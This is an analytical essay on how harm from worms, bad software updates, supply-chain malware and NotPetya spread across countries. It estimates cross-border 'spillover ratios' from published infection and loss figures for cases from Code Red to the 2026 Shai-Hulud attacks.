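Moore and colleagues measured the 2001 outbreak using the San Diego telescope and two smaller networks. They counted a machine as infected if it sent at least two web-server connection requests to addresses where no machine existed. On 19 July they found 359,104 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. At its peak, the worm was infecting more than 2,000 machines a minute. About 43.9% of the infected addresses were in the United States, 10.6% in South Korea, 5.1% in China and 4.2% in Taiwan.

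Nobody knows where Code Red came from. It put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some web pages, but Moore and colleagues found no evidence for or against Chinese involvement. The three machines that seem to have launched the first version were in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Atlanta and the Chinese city of Foshan. A programming mistake made every copy of that version try the same lists of addresses, so it spread slowly. A variant without the mistake caused the outbreak of 19 July.

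The spillover ratio, *s*, depends on where a worm started, even if the infected machines are the same. Code Red's origin is unknown, but it infected 157,694 machines in the United States and 18,141 in China. Assuming each infected machine represents the same loss, *s* for China was about 0.12 if the worm was American, and *s* for the United States was about 8.7 if it was Chinese.

The two-country game gave both rivals the same *s*, which would have been badly wrong for worms. A worm built in a country with few vulnerable machines does almost all of its harm abroad, while one built in a country with many does a large part of it at home. But even if Code Red was built in the United States, most of the machines it infected were in other countries.

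The distribution changed again as people repaired their machines. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 23 days before the main outbreak. Moore and colleagues tested a daily sample of the infected machines and found that by 14 August owners had patched 60% of those in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. If these rates held for all infected machines, South Korea went from having about a quarter as many vulnerable machines as the United States to having almost half as many. So the country with the most infections at first may not be the one that stays exposed longest.

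Counting every infected machine equally is a crude measure of harm, because Code Red did little direct damage to most of them. Its traffic also crashed routers and printers that it could not infect. The consultancy Computer Economics estimated that Code Red and Code Red II together cost $2.6 billion, but that is a worldwide total. The payload was meant to make infected machines everywhere flood a single American target, the White House website, with traffic from the 20th of each month.

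### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It fitted into one 404-byte packet, and a vulnerable machine that received the packet ran it. Slammer could send copies as fast as the machine's connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could attack. Early in the outbreak, a machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average.

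*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that *K* was about 7 per minute and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. If it had kept doubling at that rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to the 75,000 it is known to have infected in just over 16 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes. As with Code Red, the published doubling time is really 1/*K*. The growth equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, which would cut the total to 1.6 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a fuller account by the same team, says only that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

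The shortage of new targets, which pure doubling ignores, explains only a small part of the gap. With *K* at 7, the full equation predicts that the worm would infect 90% of the machines in about 1.9 minutes.

The main cause was congestion. At 4,000 probes a second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second. The actual rate peaked at about 55 million after roughly three minutes, because copies of the worm were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed under the load. The equation holds only if each new copy searches as fast as the first, which soon stopped being true for Slammer. The real time may also have been shorter than 10 minutes, since the monitors could not record exactly when each machine became infected.

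In Slammer's first half hour, Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses. They placed 42.9% in the United States, 11.8% in South Korea and 6.3% in China, and could not locate 7%. These shares are close to Code Red's, although Slammer attacked different software and appeared 18 months later. This is good evidence that the location of vulnerable machines determined where both worms spread. We can't use Slammer's origin to explain the pattern, because nobody has found its author or the first machine it infected.

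Slammer had no payload, yet airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and data-entry terminals for emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption happened because infected machines sent so much traffic that they blocked their own sites' connections. Slammer is therefore a better guide to accidents than a program built to destroy files, because a misbehaving program could do the same kind of harm just by running too fast.

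### Mirai

Mirai is the clearest example of a program spreading beyond the country where it was written. Americans wrote it, and its first known scan, on 1 August 2016, came from an American hosting company, but most of the devices it infected were in other countries.

Mirai targeted home routers, internet cameras and video recorders. An infected device tried random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If one worked, Mirai sent the device's address and password to a server run by the attackers, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while it waited for orders to flood a target with traffic.

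In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai's spread by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its probes. They could recognise a probe because it carried a number equal to the address it was sent to, a match that would occur by chance in only one of 4.3 billion packets. To avoid counting the same device under several addresses, they counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at 600,000 in November.

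The table compares the infected machines in the three telescope studies. For a country outside the ten most affected, it shows the highest share that country could have had.

| Country | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 | Mirai, September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.9% | 42.9% | at most 2.2% |
| South Korea | 10.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| China | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Taiwan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
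| Brazil | at most 2.2% | at most 1.5% | 15.0% |
| Colombia | at most 2.2% | at most 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Vietnam | at most 2.2% | at most 1.5% | 12.5% |

All three worms chose addresses more or less at random, so the difference must come mainly from which machines were vulnerable. The number of devices that accepted remote logins does not explain Mirai's spread in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Before Mirai appeared, Colombia had only 1.7% of the world's devices that offered the login service Mirai first used, while China had 22.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects the brands sold in each region, because some manufacturers shipped devices with weak default passwords. If so, one large telephone company's choice of devices could matter more to where a worm spreads than anything about the country where it was written.

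Mirai chose its targets at random, except that it skipped a list of about 340 million addresses, roughly 8% of the total, including some that belonged to the US Department of Defense. One later variant removed the department's addresses from the list.

Mirai attacked targets in different places from the devices it infected. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues observed 15,194 attacks on targets in 85 countries. About half the victims were in the United States, 6.6% in France and 6.1% in the United Kingdom. One attack on Dyn, an American company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a phone company in Liberia.

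Brazil's spillover ratio was more than 6 for infected devices, while France's was only about 0.13 for attack victims. The devices are better evidence about a system that goes wrong by itself, because nobody picked them one by one. The country of origin had by far the most victims, which seems to suggest that harm stays local, but people chose those targets, often because they ran online games. Other groups also carried out many of the attacks, because Mirai's creators had published its code on 30 September 2016.

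### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU spread from the Philippines on 4 May 2000 as an email attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU. *Information Security*, a summary by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the message usually came from someone the recipient knew. The program harmed only Windows users who ran the attachment, and it then sent itself to other people.

The "I Love You" virus needed a human action to spread, but CNN (2020) reported that it affected tens of millions of computers around the world. Jack Brock of the audit office told a Senate subcommittee that it had affected most US government agencies to some degree, mainly by disrupting their email (USIS Washington File, *GAO Official on Impact of "I Love You" Virus*, 2000).

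For a worm like this, *h* is the domestic share of a victim's contacts, which is usually much higher than the country's share of the world's machines. But each victim sends many messages at once. If every victim has 50 contacts and 98% of them are in the same country, the chance that all of one victim's messages stay in the country is 36%, and for three victims it is about 5%. One victim with a foreign colleague is enough to send the worm abroad, but the message does no harm until somebody opens it, so the actual crossing takes longer.

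In the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, Onel de Guzman, who wrote the ILOVEYOU worm, says that he wanted to steal passwords for internet access and that his first targets were all in the Philippines. "I didn't expect it would get to the US and Europe," he said. De Guzman has a reason to deny that he intended such enormous damage, but his claim is plausible because a password for an American internet provider would probably have been of little use in Manila. If it is true, ILOVEYOU caused harm on other continents even though its author had only local aims.

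### Whether people could react in time

Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved congested connections but did not limit infections, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. A government that wanted to cut its country off from the outbreak would have had only a few minutes to notice it, understand it and act. Owners of vulnerable machines could have prevented infection by installing a patch that Microsoft had released about six months before the worm appeared.

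People had hours to respond to Code Red, but few did. In the week after 24 July, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm began to spread again on 1 August.

Mirai lasted for months, and the response to it reduced the number of infected devices. Between September 2016 and February 2017, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90% on that of the Vietnamese company VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues take these declines as a sign that some operators acted against the worm. Deutsche Telekom also repaired its customers' routers soon after a variant attacked them. These companies could reach the infected devices. American authorities could arrest Mirai's creators but had no direct way to clean routers in other countries.

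Random searching is less useful on IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because its 2¹²⁸ possible addresses are far too many for any program to try. Programs that search IPv6 start from public lists of addresses, so the lists determine which countries they reach. But IPv4, the older system, remains in use, and much of the searching there is still done without regard to borders. When Degen and colleagues compared three network telescopes in different places in April 2025, they found that 37% of the senders had contacted all three within an hour.

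## Software updates and shared code

A worm has to search for vulnerable machines, but a software supplier's customers have already set up their machines to download whatever the supplier releases. A bad release therefore spreads across countries roughly in proportion to the number of customers in each, and the location of the supplier's programmers has little effect on where it goes.

### How one release reaches every customer

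Most commercial software updates itself. Engineers write the code, an automated build system turns it into a finished program, and the supplier adds a digital signature. Customers' machines look for new releases on the supplier's server, check the signature and install them, usually without anyone inspecting them. The signature proves only that the release came from the supplier, so a release still passes the check if a fault or malicious code gets in before signing.

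Suppose a faulty release does the same damage to every machine that installs it. If the supplier has 600,000 customer machines at home and 150,000 in a neighbouring country, the spillover ratio *s* for that neighbour is 150,000/600,000, or 0.25.

An attacker may be in a different country from the software supplier it exploits. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which governments attributed to Russia, entered company networks through Ukrainian tax software. The attacker is still limited to the supplier's customers, but may choose which of them to target.

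### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders entered the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. After investigating, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had tampered with Orion's build system so that it added malicious code, known as Sunburst, to the finished program without changing the source code. They tested the method in October 2019 and used it on versions that the company released between March and June 2020.

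About 33,000 customers used Orion, according to a company filing reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2020). Up to 18,000 downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where Sunburst could not contact the server that the intruders controlled. The intruders chose to pursue only a very small proportion of the rest.

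The White House counted at least nine government agencies and about 100 private companies that were hacked, according to Fox (2021) in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. That is not much higher than the figure from SolarWinds, which has an obvious reason to prefer a low one.

The installations and the break-ins were spread differently across countries. Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020) includes a map, based on the company's antivirus software, that shows the infected update reaching many major capitals outside Russia. Microsoft also identified more than 40 customers that the intruders went on to attack. About 80% of them were in the United States, and the others were in Canada, Mexico, Belgium, Spain, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. If there were exactly 40, the United States had 32 victims and the other seven countries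 had eight in total. The average *s* for those seven, relative to the United States, would then be about 0.04. Microsoft could count only its own customers, and it expected to find more victims in more places.

The intruders chose their victims, so the fact that most were in the supplier's own country is weaker evidence that harm stays local than it seems. The Record's *SolarWinds hack affected six EU agencies* reports that the intruders hacked six of the 14 European Union institutions that ran Orion. That is 43%, compared with less than 0.6% of everyone who downloaded an affected version. The Russian service evidently wanted access to governments, and the American government used Orion widely.

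An accidental fault in the same versions of Orion would not have singled out governments. If it had shut down every machine that installed them, thousands of customers would have been affected, and their locations would have matched Microsoft's map of installations much more closely. As with Code Red, the share of harm that fell abroad also depends on which country counts as the origin. Orion came from the United States, but if Russians wrote Sunburst in Russia, all the victims Microsoft listed were abroad.

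### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike failure in July 2024 was an accident, so no attacker chose the victims. CrowdStrike, another Texas company, makes a security program called Falcon. It runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a single error can crash the whole computer. Falcon regularly downloads small files that define the signs of an attack it should look for.

On 19 July, one of these files made Falcon try to use memory outside its permitted area, which crashed Windows, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains. Many machines restarted, loaded the file again and crashed again. The bad file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC and did not affect Macs or Linux machines, according to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024).

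In those 78 minutes, about 8.5 million Windows machines around the world received it and crashed. That is an average of 109,000 a minute, roughly 50 times Code Red's peak rate.

The CrowdStrike outage disrupted airports, banks and hospitals in many countries, according to The Straits Times' *Tech outage leaves China unscathed showcasing drive for self-sufficiency*. Television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Most of the people who missed flights or treatment had probably never heard of CrowdStrike, and some lived in countries where few machines had crashed.

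CrowdStrike earns more than half its revenue in the United States, according to *How did China sail through Crowdstrike outage unscathed?*, an article on the technology site ShiftDelete.Net. If the crashed machines were distributed across countries in the same way as revenue, more than 4.25 million were in the United States, and all other countries together had fewer. Their combined *s* would then be a little below 1. This is a rough guide to losses, because prices differ between customers and a hospital loses more from an hour without a computer than most offices do.

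China was the main exception. QAX, a Beijing security company, estimated that "tens of thousands" of installations were hit there, mostly at local offices of foreign companies and at joint ventures, according to the South China Morning Post. Even 100,000 would be only 1.2% of the world total. If at least 4.25 million of the installations hit were American, *s* for China was no more than about 0.024.

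QAX competes with foreign suppliers and used its report to recommend domestic ones, so it had an interest in giving this account. But the research firm Gartner agreed that only some foreign companies in China had trouble, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago. The time of day does not explain the low number either, because CrowdStrike released the file just after noon on a Friday in Beijing, when office computers would normally be on.

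China avoided the worst of the CrowdStrike outage because the company had hardly any Chinese customers. Few organisations there buy from an American company that has spoken publicly about the cyber threat from Beijing, and China also relies less on Microsoft than most countries do, according to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*.

Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage* reports that the Chinese hotel chains Homeinns and H World did not use CrowdStrike and had no trouble, while Marriott and InterContinental had to restore their Chinese businesses. All four run hotels in China, so their choice of supplier explains the difference much better than China's networks or borders do.

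For the two countries that matter most to the race argument, this case supports the locality assumption. An American product failed across much of the world but did almost no harm in China. A fault in a Chinese product that Americans avoid should likewise do little direct harm in the United States. But this protection came from decisions about one type of product, and it didn't extend to the many other countries whose airlines and hospitals had bought Falcon.

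### Packages that infect other packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code that other people share on public registries. The largest registries include npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Anyone can publish a package, as an Anthropic model did in 2026, and anyone can download one. Packages also rely on other packages, so a company may use code from people it has never heard of. Registries therefore have no customer list that would show in advance which countries a bad release would reach.

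Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that first appeared in September 2025 and returned that November, spreads through this channel by itself, as a worm does. Typically, the attackers get control of a popular package, often by tricking its maintainer into giving up a password. They publish a bad version, which other developers install as a routine update. The malware then searches those developers' machines for passwords and digital keys. If any of these allow publishing, it can put bad versions of their packages on the registry too, and the cycle repeats. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes this pattern, based on cases that the security company Sygnia investigated.

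Harmful code spreads through updates and shared code at each step because one programmer trusts code from another, who may be on a different continent. The Slammer and Code Red worms needed a flaw in the victim's software, but this kind of spread happens while the victim's software is working as designed.

Investigators attribute a long series of such attacks in 2026 to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists several tools the group tampered with, including Trivy, which programmers use to check their software for security flaws.

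The European Commission received a bad version of Trivy through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and shut off the key the next day. On 28 March, another criminal group, ShinyHunters, published the stolen data, which included names, email addresses and some messages.

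The data came from a service that hosts websites for other organisations, and may concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. Those 29 bodies were exposed because their web host used Trivy, whether or not they used it themselves. A bad release can therefore harm both the supplier's customers and those customers' clients, whom the supplier may not be able to identify.

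In a faster wave on 11 May, TeamPCP published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI within five hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* (2026). They included packages from the French AI company Mistral. By the end of May, the group had also broken into the internal code of GitHub, the American company that hosts many of the world's software projects, according to Critical Start's *TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Campaigns* (2026). Cluley's *Shai-Hulud hackers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the victims.

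On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia with a combined 14 offences (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police allege that both were leading members of TeamPCP, but no court has ruled on this yet. At a press conference in Perth the next day, police estimated that the group's code might have compromised more than 1,000 organisations worldwide and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials. They put the cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars (ramimac.me, 2026, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*).

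The police did not name the victims or say how many were Australian. Australia has only a small share of the world's software companies, so most of the victims were probably elsewhere. If the men in Perth wrote the worm, *s* for the United States was probably well above 1. But the FBI was also investigating people in several other countries, so TeamPCP may not have had a single country of origin.

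These victims are better evidence of how an accident would spread than the SolarWinds victims are. TeamPCP chose some of the tools it tampered with and some of the companies it later extorted, but the worm reached many organisations simply because of the packages they used. A faulty package that spread in the same way would probably reach a similar mix of countries.

### After the worm's code became public

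In May 2026, the source code for the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online, according to Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). The security company Truesec says members of the hacking group TeamPCP released it on cybercrime forums. Other criminals could then change the worm and run it without the group's help.

Another wave of attacks, called ChainDrop, hit npm in early August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a figure of more than 1,300. The two billion installs show how popular the packages were, but they are a poor measure of how many people the worm harmed, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and most of a month's downloads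 would have been of safe versions.

In September, researchers found an older Shai-Hulud payload in four new package releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). On 8 October, another variant appeared in a Tensorlake package and tried to steal credentials for AI services (Cross, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*).

Both attacks came after the Australian arrests. They could be the work of imitators using the published code, or of group members who were still free. According to ReversingLabs, the alleged leader had told a journalist that he left in March and that someone else took over. In either case, arresting the alleged authors did not stop the worm. Australia had jurisdiction over the two suspects but could not recall the copies of their code, much as a country cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that its developers have released.

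### Withdrawing a bad release

Unlike the victims of an ordinary worm, a supplier can withdraw a bad release for all its customers at once, whichever country they are in. CrowdStrike did not need any government's permission to replace its file in Germany or Japan. The table compares the three cases, with the European Commission's breach as the example of an attack on shared code.

| Case | Who could withdraw the release | How long before the response | What damage remained |
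|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | SolarWinds | Up to nine months after release | Intruders who had created other ways in |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Crashed machines that needed repair |
| Trivy at the European Commission | Trivy's developer, Aqua Security | Six days before the Commission shut off the stolen key | Stolen data, which criminals had published |

CrowdStrike could act quickly because the crashes were obvious. However, a machine stuck restarting often could not stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so someone had to repair it by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repairs may have been almost complete. But it includes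 machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action could have been larger than 1%.

Sunburst was built to stay hidden, so for months SolarWinds had no reason to withdraw the update that carried it. According to Palo Alto Networks, Sunburst's traffic began in April 2020 and peaked in July, perhaps because many customers were slow to install the update. The delay would have protected them if anyone had noticed the problem in the spring. SolarWinds' *An update on SUPERNOVA and our support for customers* records that the company disclosed the attack on 13 December and issued two fixes over the next two days.

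Microsoft and other companies also took over the internet domain that Sunburst contacted. The malware had a kill switch that stopped it if looking up the domain returned certain addresses, so the companies made the lookup return one. This worked in every country where Sunburst was still contacting the domain. But FireEye, the security company that found the kill switch, warned that using it would not remove intruders who had already set up other ways into a network, Krebs on Security reported.

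Governments had to deal with those networks separately. *Emergency Directive 21-01*, issued by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, required federal agencies to disconnect Orion immediately and keep the machines off their networks until CISA told them to rebuild. CISA could not give such an order to a ministry in Belgium or a company in Mexico. The supplier could withdraw its product worldwide, but each victim, or its government, had to find the intruders.

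Stolen credentials make it harder to clean up after an attack on shared code. A registry can delete a bad package, as npm did with Tensorlake's, but deleting it does not cancel any passwords the malware has already sent to its operators. The FBI advises victims to treat stolen data and credentials as a persistent risk, because associated criminals may use them long after the original attack. In Perth, an FBI official also said the bureau could not be certain every copy of the infected software was gone.

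Some victims reinfect themselves. Sygnia found companies that had published infected packages and also used them internally, so restoring a clean machine could bring the malware back. Victims usually cancel stolen access first, but Cross reports that the October variant could delete their files if they did so before removing the malware.

Waiting to install new releases would prevent some of this damage. The FBI recommends that organisations wait a minimum period, such as seven days, after a package is published before installing it, so that others have time to find malicious code. This would stop a bad release that somebody discovers within a week, but not one like Sunburst, which went unnoticed for months. It would also delay repairs for flaws that attackers are already using. And if everyone waited, fewer people would be running the new version and noticing its faults.

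A supplier can get a similar benefit by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to a random 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, though they would still have been spread across the world. To keep the early failures in the United States, the company would have had to start with American customers only. This is technically simple, since some malware already checks which country a machine is in before doing damage, but domestic customers would have to take more of the risk.

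## Company networks and trade: how an attack on one country was paid for in others

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began with a software update that hardly anyone outside Ukraine had a reason to install. Most of the infected companies were in Ukraine, but companies elsewhere lost most of the money. The malware reached them through their internal networks. Many of their customers also lost money because goods and services did not arrive.

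Harm can also cross a border through a service that customers in several countries share, as it did in the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat. A country that avoids foreign software therefore blocks only some of the routes harm can take.

### From an accounting program into global networks

Companies in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. Before 14 April 2017, attackers got into the system that distributed its updates, according to an internal report by the American drug company Merck. The report appears in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling on whether Merck's insurers had to cover its losses. The attackers put a backdoor in the updates, which Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded automatically. On 27 June, they used the backdoor to install NotPetya.

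NotPetya encrypted a machine's files and left Windows unable to start. A message demanded $300 for the key, but the Slovak security company ESET (2017) found that the attackers could not supply it. The ransom demand disguised a payload that destroyed data.

NotPetya searched each infected machine's internal network for other machines to infect. It could enter unpatched machines using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also copied passwords from the infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines through either of two ordinary Windows administration tools. A password copied from one unpatched computer could therefore give it access to hundreds of patched ones.

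NotPetya searched only for machines that were nearby in network terms, whereas Code Red and Slammer tried random internet addresses. It still reached more than 60 countries. A multinational's offices connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that let distant machines communicate as if they were in one building, so its internal network crosses borders. ESET found that the affected companies outside Ukraine had VPN links to branches or business partners in Ukraine. According to Fortune's *Police Suggest Petya Ransomware Attack Was a Distraction* (2017), the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said that every known German case had started in a Ukrainian subsidiary.

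NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. The chairman of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, said it had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers over ten days, SecurityWeek reported.

The damage to a company depended on how closely its offices' systems were connected. The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. Microsoft protected itself by cutting all of Ukraine off from its network, a decision one of its executives had "seconds" to make, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. Governments do not control these links between a private company's offices.

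### Infections in Ukraine, losses elsewhere

ESET found 75.24% of infections in Ukraine, 9.06% in Germany, 5.81% in Poland and 0.8% in Russia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The ten worst-hit countries in ESET's figures were all in central, eastern or southern Europe, but ESET counted only its own customers. The Russian security company Kaspersky, whose customers are distributed differently, saw most of the early victims in Ukraine and Russia (*More than 50% of organizations attacked by ExPetr (Petya) cryptolocker*, 2017).

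Nobody knows what share of the infected machines were in Ukraine, because Microsoft's data are incomplete. They show fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide, with more than 70% in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, which seems to support ESET. But Merck alone had twice that many, so Microsoft's data must have missed most machines inside large companies. If nearly all of Merck's were outside Ukraine, adding them to Microsoft's total would cut Ukraine's share from 70% to about 23%. Microsoft probably missed many Ukrainian machines too.

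The number of affected companies is a better guide. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 in their country, according to the security researchers Cisco Talos, while the German agency knew of only a few dozen in Germany. Ukraine clearly had the most victims, even if it did not have three quarters of the infected machines.

The reported losses were distributed very differently. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) collected them from company filings and press reports for eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia.

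| Company | Home country | Reported loss | What stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $670 million | Production, research and sales, including some vaccines |
| FedEx | United States | $400 million | TNT Express, its European delivery business |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million | Container bookings and port terminals |
| Mondelez | United States | $180 million | Distribution of food products |
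| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | United States | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | Germany | $43 million | Email at several sites |
| WPP | United Kingdom | $15 million | Part of its computer systems |

The total is about $1.8 billion. The four American companies account for 74% of it, although the United States was not among ESET's ten worst-hit countries.

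In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer, a researcher and reinsurance broker, puts Ukraine's own loss at most at about $560 million, or 0.5% of its GDP. The evidence for this figure is weak, because Johansmeyer traced it to a remark by Ukraine's finance minister, who called it the "boldest assumption" and gave no known method. The true loss may have been as low as $200 million.

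If the highest Ukrainian estimate, the minister's, is right, Ukraine bore about 24% of the combined $2.4 billion. Ukraine's share looks smaller than it was because listed companies have to disclose serious losses and small Ukrainian businesses do not. But Ukraine's losses would have had to be more than three times the minister's estimate to match those of these eight companies. The financial losses were therefore much less concentrated in Ukraine than the victims were.

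A company's home country is only a rough guide to who paid. Much of FedEx's loss arose in Europe, and shareholders can live anywhere. Insurance also moved costs between countries. The attack on Ukraine damaged Merck, an American company, whose insurers refused to pay because its policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". The New Jersey court ruled in May 2023 that this exclusion did not apply. European insurers, including Spain's Mapfre, the Vienna Insurance Group and a syndicate at Lloyd's of London, therefore faced part of the bill.

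### How firm the $10 billion figure is

Most accounts, including Bateman's (2020) report on cyber insurance for the Carnegie Endowment, put NotPetya's worldwide cost at $10 billion. In February 2018, the White House said only that the attack caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). HYPR, a security company, attributes the $10 billion figure to Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, but gives no calculation.

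In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer tried to rebuild the total from known victims' losses and reached $4.9 billion. This includes up to $560 million for Ukraine, about $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk, and a combined $1.3 billion for Mondelez, the French company Saint-Gobain and several others. Johansmeyer assumes that victims without a published estimate lost little, because a large listed company would have had to disclose a serious loss. Private companies, hospitals and government agencies have no such duty, so some of the missing $5.1 billion could be real.

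Even the traced half is uncertain. FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million, and the $1 billion estimate comes from informal tracking by the insurance data company Verisk. Merck's $1.7 billion comes from insurance data and is far above the $670 million it reported for 2017. Separate figures in Asia Insurance Review put insured losses at $3 billion, but these can't simply be added to the other figures because they cover losses at the same companies. I would treat $10 billion as an official's rough estimate that is perhaps about right, and about $5 billion as the part anyone has traced.

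### What came back to Russia

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. The Kremlin had already rejected such accusations. The malware also infected the Russian oil company Rosneft, the steel company Evraz and Home Credit bank, and sources told Reuters that it had reached the gas company Gazprom. If these infections followed the pattern ESET found in other countries, the malware came back to Russia through its business ties with Ukraine.

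Johansmeyer estimates Russia's loss at about $245 million, in several steps:

- Merck and Maersk lost between 0.65% and 1% of their annual revenue, with Merck's loss taken after insurance. The same shares of revenue at Rosneft and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, would be $880 million to $1.4 billion.
- Both Russian companies kept operating, so Johansmeyer takes only 20% of the lower figure, or about $180 million.
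- The four largest Western victims account for 73.5% of the traced losses. If Rosneft and Sberbank had the same share of Russia's losses, the Russian total would be $245 million.

Johansmeyer admits that the 20% is arbitrary, and the method does not measure Russia's loss directly. But even a large error in the estimate would leave Russia's loss well below the combined loss of other countries. If Russia, the country of origin, lost $245 million, the spillover ratio *s* is about 2.3 for Ukraine and at least 5.5 for the United States, counting only the four American companies in the table. All other countries together lost about 20 times as much as Russia if the total is the traced $4.9 billion, and about 40 times as much if it is $10 billion. Even if Russia lost three times the estimate, the other countries lost nearly seven times as much as Russia on the lower total.

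This matters for accidents because much of the harm outside Ukraine may have been accidental. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far NotPetya could spread, and later called the damage to large companies worldwide "most probably" unintended (ESET, 2018). The attackers may instead have wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, or not cared how far it spread. But none of these explanations makes Rosneft a likely target.

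Johansmeyer concludes that Russia's self-inflicted loss, about 0.016% of its GDP, was too small to change its government's calculations, and suggests that states worry too much about spillover from cyber operations. The small loss is less reassuring for the countries that were harmed, because it gives Russia little reason to be more careful.

### A satellite service shared across Europe

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disrupted part of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet network. They cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Viasat's customers in Germany shared an internet supplier with those in Ukraine, but no internal network. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*,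 a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre.

The attack also stopped operators from remotely monitoring or controlling thousands of wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept generating power automatically.

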